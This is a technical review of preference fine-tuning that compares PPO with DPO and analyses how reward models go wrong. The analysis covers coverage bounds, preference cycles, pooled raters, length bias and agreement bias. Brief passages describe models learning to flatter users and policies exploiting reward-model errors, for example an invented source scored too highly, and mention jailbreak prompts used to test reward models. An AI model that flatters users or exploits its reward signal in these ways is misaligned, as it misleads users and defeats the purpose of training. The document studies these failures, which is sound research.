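Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO on all five datasets. Its tests run the code, so a judge's preference for long answers can't affect the result. On average, PPO raised the starting model's coding score by 1.3 points and DPO lowered it by 1.6, so more than half of PPO's lead comes from the drop under DPO. The gap is wider when tests also supply the reward during training. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 44.4% of introductory problems after PPO and 34.2% after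 iterative DPO.

PPO's average lead on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other. Together with the SafeRLHF results, this suggests that PPO's advantage on safety is large when the preference pairs are harmful, contradictory or unlike the starting model's own answers, and close to zero otherwise.

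PPO's average lead on reasoning again comes mostly from one dataset, Nectar, where it led by 5.4 points. Across the other datasets, it led by about 0.3 points on average. PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, even without examples of how to do so.

Chat results vary the most. PPO's lead in instruction following was almost zero on the 13-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points on Llama 3. On AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks in that category, PPO already led by 3.4 points on the 13-billion-parameter model. Language models judge many of these tests, so a preference for longer answers could inflate a lead more here than in other categories.

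The only direct comparison of DPO and PPO on summarisation described here is in the DPO paper, where DPO led by four points. Swamy and colleagues later found that fresh samples beat fixed pairs on the same task, which is evidence against an advantage for DPO. The evidence for DPO is stronger on truthfulness, where it beat PPO on four of the five datasets and again on Llama 3. Neither method improved factual knowledge much, and every factuality score on the 13-billion-parameter model stayed within a point of where it began.

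## Why does PPO often gain more from the same labels?

Methods that sample new responses usually beat DPO on fixed pairs, even though sampling adds no human judgement and the equivalence theorems give DPO and two-stage RLHF the same optimum. The best-supported explanation is that a network needs fewer labels to learn to score finished responses accurately than to learn to write good ones. Training on fresh samples scored by the more accurate reward model then improves the policy. DPO's weak control over how far the policy drifts from the reference policy explains another part of the gap. Most of the evidence comes from online forms of DPO, so it supports sampling in general more than it supports PPO.

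### The gap in a controlled experiment

Comparisons of DPO and PPO usually change both the loss and the training data, but Swamy and colleagues changed only the data. They used Reddit summarisation, Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and about 93,000 preference pairs. The DPO policy and the reward model started from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same pairs. Their architectures differed only in the linear layer that produced the reward model's single score.

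For the runs they call online DPO, Swamy and colleagues did one round of iterative DPO, with 25 summaries of each post and the same settings as in the offline run.

The online policy's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about that size as the researchers used smaller fractions of the dataset. With 600 test posts, the sampling error of a win rate is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Poor tuning of offline DPO is also unlikely, because the researchers spent a long time on its settings and got much better scores than earlier papers had.

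Extra training steps don't account for the gap either. When training continued from a finished DPO policy, a round of online DPO improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did. The reward model was trained only on labels the policy had already been trained on, so DPO had evidently left some of the information in those labels unused.

A policy might also win by exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments. To check, Swamy and colleagues calculated the training objective itself, which combines the likelihood of the human labels with a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. The round of online DPO improved this objective too.

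### Drift from the reference policy

RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, but DPO's loss uses only responses in the dataset. A DPO policy can therefore move far from the reference policy on responses outside the dataset.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem about coverage. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

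$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires one bound, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, to hold for every policy. Local coverage requires a bound, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Suppose the dataset's responses come from the reference policy, and both methods estimate the true reward on such responses with a mean squared error of ε. Then the amounts by which they fall short of the best possible KL-penalised reward are at most of the order

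$$\text{DPO:}\;\; C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF:}\;\; C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one, and can be far smaller.

RLHF needs only local coverage because its KL divergence from the reference policy is bounded. Suppose every reward model score lies between −R and R, which is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise scores. The reference policy incurs no KL penalty, and the optimised policy must score at least as well on the objective. It can gain at most 2R in reward, so its penalty is at most 2R and its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit.

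A small case shows what can go wrong without one. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. With β = 1, let the optimal probabilities be 0.4 and 0.6. A DPO policy whose implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both responses gives them probabilities of about 0.396 and 0.594. The remaining 1% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. Xu and colleagues' earlier counterexample needed a large error in the implicit reward, but this one works with an arbitrarily small error.

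The infinity disappears in a real language model because the model gives every response some probability. If the reference probability of the third response were 10⁻²⁰, the KL divergence would rise from 0.02 to 0.42, a substantial but not disastrous increase. Global coverage then holds formally, but with a constant too large to be useful. Among about 10²⁴⁹ possible summaries, at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less, so a bound that covers every policy must be at least 10²⁴⁹.

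The guarantee for RLHF can also be very loose. With scores between −2 and 2 and β at 0.05, it allows a KL divergence of 80. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can grow exponentially with the divergence, and they have to assume it stays reasonably small.

Their experiments give a better idea of how much drift matters. They added a KL penalty to DPO's loss and measured it on fresh samples from the policy. The method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), needs no reward model, because nobody has to score the samples. On Reddit summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, it beat DPO at both model sizes:

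| Pythia model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Limiting drift helps, but drift is only part of the explanation, because Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates on summarisation are still below published results for PPO.

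Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the coverage paper, came to the same view. They point out that SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy, and that online methods also lead on tasks where staying close to the reference policy has little value. They add that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser, but this point is weaker because the online runs applied it to responses the policy had just generated, where it can limit drift more effectively.

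Poor coverage doesn't always hurt DPO, because a network can generalise correctly to responses outside the dataset. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three equally probable responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If raters prefer the second response to the first, training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. The third response has the most of the second feature, so it gains the most probability. A shift large enough to raise it to 67% lowers the preferred response from 33% to 24%. A developer would want this update if the third response is the best of the three, but it does harm if the third response is the worst, and the developer can't tell from the preference pair which is the case.

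### Fresh samples and negative gradients

Another explanation is that training works better on responses sampled from the current policy, which is called on-policy sampling. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared supervised, contrastive and reinforcement learning methods, first on small illustrative problems and then on full-scale language models. They examined the effects of on-policy sampling and of a negative gradient, which is an update that lowers the probability of a bad response. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone uses neither, DPO uses only the negative gradient, and PPO and online DPO use both.

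Suppose response B beats A in half the pairs, and C beats B in the other half. A model trained to imitate the preferred responses writes B half the time and C half the time. A negative gradient also uses the comparisons that B lost, so it moves probability from B to C. Tajwar and colleagues call objectives that do this mode-seeking, because they concentrate probability on the best responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data.

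On-policy sampling matters most when the reward model gives its highest scores to responses outside the dataset, whose probabilities DPO never updates directly. According to Song and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues concluded that a contrastive loss with fresh samples was the best choice in most cases. Song and colleagues also report that Tang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly found that online methods performed better, tested a range of other explanations, and concluded that a high-quality policy requires on-policy sampling.

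Swamy and colleagues object that this conclusion lacks a mechanism, because the reward model that scores the fresh samples was trained on the old pairs.

Redundant samples might still make the best policy easier to find, just as filling in a few more squares of a Sudoku puzzle makes it easier to solve even if the original squares already determined the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning dataset to their online runs, which nearly tripled the amount of training data but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is limited. The online runs already had tens of thousands of fresh pairs, so we can infer little about the value of the first ones from the effect of adding more.

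Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues is more favourable to on-policy sampling. The human-labelled pairs contain summaries from many models. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies do from this variety, they built a narrower dataset, in which the supervised fine-tuned policy wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose between them. One round of online DPO from that same policy now did only about as well as offline DPO. A round started from the finished DPO policy still brought an improvement.

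Swamy and colleagues conclude that online training's advantage does not come from a varied dataset. Their experiment also suggests that the source of the pairs matters. When the fixed pairs came from the starting policy, the first round of online training lost its advantage, and sampling helped again only after the policy had changed. If the advantage came entirely from the reward model's greater accuracy, the first round should have shown some gain too.

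### Judging is easier to learn than writing

A DPO policy is also a reward model, so its accuracy can be compared directly with that of a standard one. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scorer from the same checkpoint and labels: a standard reward model, a policy that scores a response by its log-probability without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out human pairs, the standard reward model predicted people's choices best and the implicit reward predicted them worst.

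They then used each scorer for best-of-N sampling on summaries from the supervised and DPO policies. As N grew, the scorers' win rates settled into the same order. Forcing a score to be a sum of token log-probabilities therefore made it less accurate, and including the reference policy made it even less accurate.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. Swamy and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who observed that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than a standard reward model to responses unlike its training data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO learned the reward less well than a standard reward model did, using Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with DP3O also suggested this weakness.

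These results show that the policy can gain from the reward model, but they don't explain why it does, even though the two networks have nearly the same architecture, start from the same weights and learn from the same labels. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a generation–verification gap: for many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a reader can tell that a summary leaves out the main point of a post even if they couldn't write a good one themselves.

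Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis requires that the true reward is a simpler function than the best policy, and that training needs fewer labels to find simple functions than complicated ones. Under these conditions, fitting a reward model tends to produce a simple one, and reinforcement learning has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. They prove that two-stage RLHF returns the policy in this smaller set that best fits the labels, if the networks can represent the relevant functions exactly.

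The hypothesis is compatible with the data processing inequality. Many functions fit a small dataset. A network's built-in tendency towards simple functions helps to choose between them, and it helps more when the target function is simple.

Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They then tried two tasks where online training should have no advantage if the hypothesis is correct.

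In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries. Such short summaries need little planning, and writing a good one should be about as hard as recognising one. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them and judged the results. Online DPO improved on the offline policy by at most about one point.

The second task kept the normal length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A reward model could reproduce this score perfectly only if it encoded the reference summary for every post, and a policy that encoded those summaries could output them directly. Online DPO did not improve the score, while a second offline pass over the pairs raised it slightly.

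Both predictions came true, but each result has other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave a policy little room to drift and are much easier to cover with a fixed dataset, so the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model can't infer from a new post which words one particular person used to summarise it. An inaccurate reward model would give online training no advantage, regardless of how hard judging is compared with writing.

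The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close once there are enough labels to teach the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this, even with the full dataset, and infer that summarisation would need far more labels than they had. They say only that they failed to falsify the hypothesis and found less evidence against it than against the others. They did not measure how complex the learned reward models and policies were, but suggest doing so in future work.

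### What a policy has to learn at each token

A policy's target is more complicated than a reward model's because the probability of each token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. The policy therefore has to learn a value for every partial response. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy as

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\; e^{\,q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta}$$

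When $y_t$ ends the response, $q^*$ is simply the true reward $r^*(x,y)$. At every earlier token, it is a kind of average over what could come next:

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\,q^*(s\mid x,\,y_{\le t})/\beta}\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the next token. In the question about South Africa's president, suppose an answer earns a reward of 2 if it names Ramaphosa and 0 if it names Zuma, with β = 1. The reference policy starts its answer with one of three words:

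| First word | Reference probability | How the reference policy continues | Value $q^*$ | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyril | 0.20 | always Ramaphosa | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| The | 0.50 | names Ramaphosa 60% of the time, Zuma 40% | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Jacob | 0.30 | always Zuma | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A reward model has to learn only which name the finished answer contains. The policy has to learn that starting with "The" has a value of 1.58, which depends on the reference policy as well as on what people want. If the reference policy named Ramaphosa only 10% of the time after "The", the value would fall to 0.49 and the optimal probability of "The" to 0.32, even though the reward for each finished answer would be the same.

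DPO has to learn these values from the preference pairs alone. Two-stage RLHF uses the labels only to learn the reward for finished responses, and reinforcement learning then works out the values by sampling continuations and scoring them. That takes a great deal of computation but no more labels. Swamy and colleagues make the same point about rewards and policies. Each determines the other, but finding the optimal policy for a reward means solving a hard reinforcement learning problem. A method that fits the policy directly has to learn the solution from its labels.

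### How many more labels DPO can need

Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which this difference causes a measurable loss of accuracy. Each response has two tokens, each described by $d$ numerical features. The reward is sparse, so only $k$ of the first token's features directly affect it. The error is the mean squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps over the $n$ pairs in the dataset.

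The second token's features include a term that depends on all the features of the first token. The reward model's input is the finished response, which includes this term, so it only has to find the $k$ relevant features. The term is the same for every possible second token, so it cancels out of the policy's probabilities for that token. The policy has to account for it in the probability of the first token instead, which makes all $d$ features relevant there.

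For a numerical illustration, take 1,000 features and 10 million pairs. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which effective reward models used between 4.2% and 7.5% of their features, so let 50 features matter. Ignoring constants, the theorem gives these error rates:

| Method | Error rate | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model restricted to $k$ features | $k\log d / n$ | 0.000035 |
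| Reward model with an $\ell_1$ penalty | $\sqrt{k\log d / n}$ | 0.0059 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.0001 |

The restricted reward model's error is about a third of DPO's. If only five features mattered, it would be 29 times smaller. Once $n$ is large enough, no other way of fitting the same policy can improve on DPO's rate in the worst case.

However, nobody could run the method in the first row at this size, because it has to find the best set of 50 features out of 1,000, and there are about 10⁸⁵ such sets. The usual practical substitute is the $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalises the total size of the model's weights and so pushes most of them to zero. Its guarantee here is much worse than DPO's. The $\ell_1$ guarantee is weaker wherever the lower limit for DPO applies, because that limit requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, and at that size the $\ell_1$ guarantee is always weaker than DPO's.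 The penalised reward model may do better in practice, since a guarantee is only an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

The construction is also very specific. In every labelled response, the second token repeats the first. Both methods receive the correct weights for the second token in advance, and the reference policy chooses the second token without regard to the first. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly extend to three or more tokens, but they expect the same problem to appear in longer responses. A companion theorem about the finished policies doesn't establish which is better, because with the numbers above, its lower limit on DPO's shortfall is 0.10 and its upper limit on RLHF's is 0.19.

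The experiments are more relevant to real preference data. Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once as a standard reward model. They did this separately for labels of which answer was better overall and which was safer. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. On both kinds of label, the standard reward model learned more from small datasets than DPO's implicit reward did.

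## How does a reward model come to be wrong?

Training on fresh samples helps only if the reward model scores them accurately. Its scores, the proxy reward, can differ from the true reward for four reasons. The network may be too limited to represent what people want. People may not choose in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The labels may favour something the developers don't want, such as length or flattery. There may also be too few labels to determine the scores of responses outside the dataset.

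### Limited capacity

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. According to Liu and colleagues, the list has 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If none of these numbers reflects whether a claim is correct, no set of weights can reward correctness. Training can change how the network computes the numbers, but a small network is limited in what it can compute.

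Suppose people like a reminder to check a recent source when the facts may have changed, as with the question about South Africa's president, and find it annoying otherwise. Its true reward is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. A reward model that can't distinguish these questions must give the reminder the same value on all of them. If 70% of the prompts concern changing facts, the reminder wins 59% of comparisons, and the best fit is a bonus of 0.37 on every question. More labels would make this estimate more precise, but the reminder would still earn a bonus where people dislike it.

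Developers often accept a small reward model to save memory. Shi and colleagues point out that InstructGPT used one with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how accuracy on held-out data changes with the reward model's size:

| Reward model | Reddit summaries (%) | Helpful dialogue (%) | Factual consistency (%) |
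|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 65.8 | 66.7 | 86.7 |
| T5, 770 million | 69.3 | 68.5 | 88.3 |
| T5, 3 billion | 71.4 | 69.2 | 91.3 |
| T5-XXL | 79.5 | 71.5 | 92.9 |

Larger models did better on all three tasks, but capacity is only one possible reason. Larger pretrained networks tend to generalise better from the same labels, and T5-XXL came from a different pretraining run. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing summaries, so a small network may be enough for some tasks.

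Shi and colleagues deliberately weakened a reward model by freezing most of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and training only its last block and scoring layer. RLHF with this reward model produced a worse policy than online DPO. The result doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, because the weak model also had to learn from a finite set of labels. Limited capacity and limited data often occur together. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model merged from several expert networks, lists both as conditions that make a reward model easier to exploit.

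### Preference cycles

Even a network of unlimited size has to give each response a single score, and some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. Take three correct answers to the question about South Africa's president. Answer A gives only the name, B adds advice to check a recent source, and C adds a paragraph of background.

| Rater | What the rater wants | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
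| 1 | brevity | A, B, C |
| 2 | caution, then detail | B, C, A |
| 3 | detail, but no disclaimers | C, A, B |

Each rater is consistent, but together their rankings form the cycle described earlier, with two-to-one majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores all three equally and predicts a 50% preference in every pair, although 67% of raters prefer the majority's choice. Its average loss can't fall below 0.693 however many labels the raters supply. A model that could assign each pair its own probability would reach 0.637.

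Single raters can be inconsistent too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of cyclic preferences from studies going back to 1954.

### Pooled raters

Pooling raters can distort the scores even when there is no cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity and instructions are common examples.

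They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and value the information at +10, while everyone else finds it a nuisance and values it at −1. Its average value is +1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response that includes it 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't. This happens because a comparison records which response a person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

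Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. Pooling doesn't distort the ranking if disagreement among raters acts like random noise of the same kind for every response. The disagreement in the Pell Grant example isn't like that, because the people who want the information want it far more than the others want to avoid it.

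They also prove that the standard method, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model, instead ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and no limit on the network. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins, and it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

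A would regain its lead over B if C were missing from the dataset, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses people compared. This dependence also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, because A would come first if its supporters falsely ranked C above B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

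| Training labels | Jailbreak rate (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The pooled model scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time, even though half its labels came from raters who were trying to prevent such responses. HH-RLHF records which instructions the raters had, so a developer could train two reward models and decide how to combine them. Many other datasets don't allow this because nobody recorded how each rater interpreted the task.

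### Near-duplicate alternatives

In some datasets, raters pick the best of several responses instead of the better of two. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to these choices assumes that adding an option never changes the relative popularity of the others. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this fails for text. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, half should choose "dog" when offered "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline", a synonym for "cat", shouldn't change that, but the model predicts that only a third will then choose "dog".

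The error can make a reward model prefer the less popular kind of answer. Suppose 60% of raters want an informative answer and 40% want a concise one. If each query has two nearly identical informative answers and one concise answer, each informative answer gets 30% of the choices and the concise one gets 40%. The fitted reward model then scores the concise answer 0.29 higher than either informative one. With one answer of each kind, it would correctly score the informative answer 0.41 higher.

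Xu, Dong and colleagues reproduced this with a small PaLM 2 reward model and answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for the raters and chose the more informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted these choices with about 70% accuracy. When each training query had three informative answers and one concise one, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

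Ordinary preference pairs largely avoid this fault. Converting multi-way choices to pairs by matching the chosen response with each rejected one doesn't help in the example above, though Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that converting to pairs could be more robust. The concise answer beats a given informative answer in 40% of queries and loses to it in 30%, so the fitted gap is still 0.29 in the wrong direction. Full rankings would solve the problem, because 60% of raters would put both informative answers above the concise one.

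### Labels that favour length

A reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still be wrong if the raters, or the way a company collects their choices, favour the wrong thing. Length is the best-documented case. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets and found that scores rose strongly with length on all of them. They then retrained the models after balancing the pairs so that the longer response no longer won more often:

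| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with length | Accuracy after balancing (%) | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human labels | 61.5 | 0.72 | 52.6 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange, votes | 70.0 | 0.55 | 61.9 | −0.09 |
| RLCD, synthetic labels | 80.0 | 0.67 | 73.1 | 0.62 |

Longer responses were preferred only slightly more often in the original datasets, so the reward models exaggerated a weak pattern. Length is easy for a network to detect, unlike accuracy and relevance. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance, which suggests that the first model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so other features of those responses must have acted as proxies for length.

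Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, and a reward model should prefer them in those cases. Singhal and colleagues found that PPO with a reward for length alone did almost as well as PPO with the learned reward, but they compared the two using a simulated judge that may itself favour length. Their models date from 2023, but the existing reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used in 2025 also favoured long answers.

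### Labels that favour agreement

The evidence on flattery has become more mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) used a regression to find which of 23 features predicted people's choices between paired responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the strongest predictors, other things being equal. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

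Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated valid claims from invalid ones. It used 41,783 interactions, drawn from three datasets, in which the user made a claim. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, and it matched people's judgements of inappropriate agreement in about 92% of test cases. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

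| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the common view that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena figure of +23.4 is a serious exception, because the volunteers tended to prefer the response that supported the user even though the user was wrong.

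If users are usually right, raters will usually reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. These results can't be compared directly with the 2023 regression, which held other features constant. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually come from different models, so a more agreeable response may have won because it was better in other ways.

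The differences between the datasets probably reflect choices about how to collect labels, which a team takes on when it uses an existing dataset. For HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers wrote requests and judged the answers. Volunteers voted in Chatbot Arena, and annotators recruited in five countries labeled Community Alignment as part of a study of differences in values.

### Too few labels to determine the score

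The label on the South Africa pair doesn't record whether the rater cared about correctness, length or caution. Three reward models that each reward one of these properties fit the pair equally well, but disagree about new responses:

| Response | Rewards correctness | Rewards length | Rewards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared: "Jacob Zuma" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compared: Ramaphosa, with advice to check | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
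| New: "Cyril Ramaphosa" | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| New: a long, confident paragraph naming Zuma | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

All three have a loss of 0.20 on the pair. Other pairs would separate them, but tens of thousands of labels can't separate all the properties a response has.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this disagreement. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times on the same data, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so they added a small penalty that pulled each pair's scores towards a sum of zero to make scores comparable across models.

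The 25 reward models in each group had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below one point on both summarisation and dialogue. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time. Some of those disagreements were probably between equally good responses. However, models from other pretraining runs scored a model's top response much lower than that model did, so each model was scoring its own top response too high. The gap persisted in the larger models.

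A team can use such disagreement as a warning that the labels don't determine a response's score. Agreement is less informative, because it can come from a shared bias. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, several reward models all gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. Training more models on the same labels can expose the effects of too little data, but not a preference for length that all the models learned from those labels.

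### What more labels would cure

Misspecification remains however many labels of the same kind a team collects, while estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows. Ye and colleagues separate the two in a theorem about how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible true reward. In simplified form, the average shortfall after training on $n$ pairs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta)\big] = R(\bar\theta) + \frac{V}{n} + \text{smaller terms}$$

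Here $\hat\theta$ is the model fitted to the $n$ pairs, and $\bar\theta$ is the model that unlimited pairs would give. $R(\bar\theta)$ is the error from misspecification, which is zero if the network can represent the true reward and people choose as the model assumes. $V/n$ is the estimation error, and doubling the number of pairs halves it. Ye and colleagues propose a training method that reduces $V$ but leaves $R(\bar\theta)$ unchanged.

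The theorem doesn't cover biased labels, because its true reward is whatever the raters' choices reflect. If raters like flattery, a policy with no shortfall flatters them as much as they want. More labels from the same raters would only make the reward model reproduce the bias more precisely.

With a static dataset, the options for correcting each fault are as follows:

| Source of error | Would more labels of the same kind help? | What can a team do without new labels? |
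|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | no | train a larger reward model |
| False model of choice | no | use a different choice model, or separate the raters if the dataset identifies them |
| Biased labels | no | remove or reweight pairs, if the team knows the bias |
| Thin data | yes | very little |

Biased labels and thin data are the hardest to correct because the missing information has to come from people. Reweighting can remove a bias only if the team has already identified it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend it for bias toward agreement, but the attempt to balance length shows how much it can reduce accuracy.

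When data is thin, more labels would help most on the kinds of responses that are rare in the dataset. If one response in 10,000 has an unusual property, a dataset of 60,000 pairs contains about twelve examples of it. Training can make that property common in the policy's responses, but no rater will compare the new examples, so the reward model's scores for them will go uncorrected for the rest of the run.

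### What benchmark scores predict

Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench measure how often a reward model ranks the better of two prepared responses first. The scores help identify a plainly bad reward model, but they don't reliably predict which of two decent ones will train the better policy. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, extra preference data raised a reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points but left the PPO policy slightly worse.

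That is a single comparison from 2024, but the errors described above are reasons to expect similar results. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of the same size that had nearly the same accuracy on prepared pairs but often chose different responses. A benchmark whose labels favour longer responses would also give a higher score to a reward model with the same bias.

An average can also hide serious errors on particular prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores to reflect disagreement in the labels. Ranking responses by the average of that range gave a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, while ranking them by a score near the bottom gave 13.4%. Both methods had 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, so they would have scored equally on a benchmark of ordinary requests.

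Using the reward model to choose the best of N responses from the policy is a more realistic test, because it scores the kind of text it will have to score in training. The test can still overestimate how much the reward model will help PPO. The 70-billion-parameter reward model of Ivison and colleagues improved best-of-16 sampling far more than it improved the PPO policy.

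## What does PPO do with a reward model's errors?

PPO makes high-scoring responses more probable, so responses that the reward model scores too highly become more common during training. This may do little harm early in a run, because most high scores are accurate. Later, the policy moves towards responses that the preference pairs barely cover, and its true reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

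### How a rare error takes over

Suppose the reference policy produces response A with probability 0.6, B with 0.39 and C with 0.01. The reward model correctly scores A at 0 and B at 1, but it scores C at 2 when C's true reward is −1. C might be a fluent answer with an invented source.

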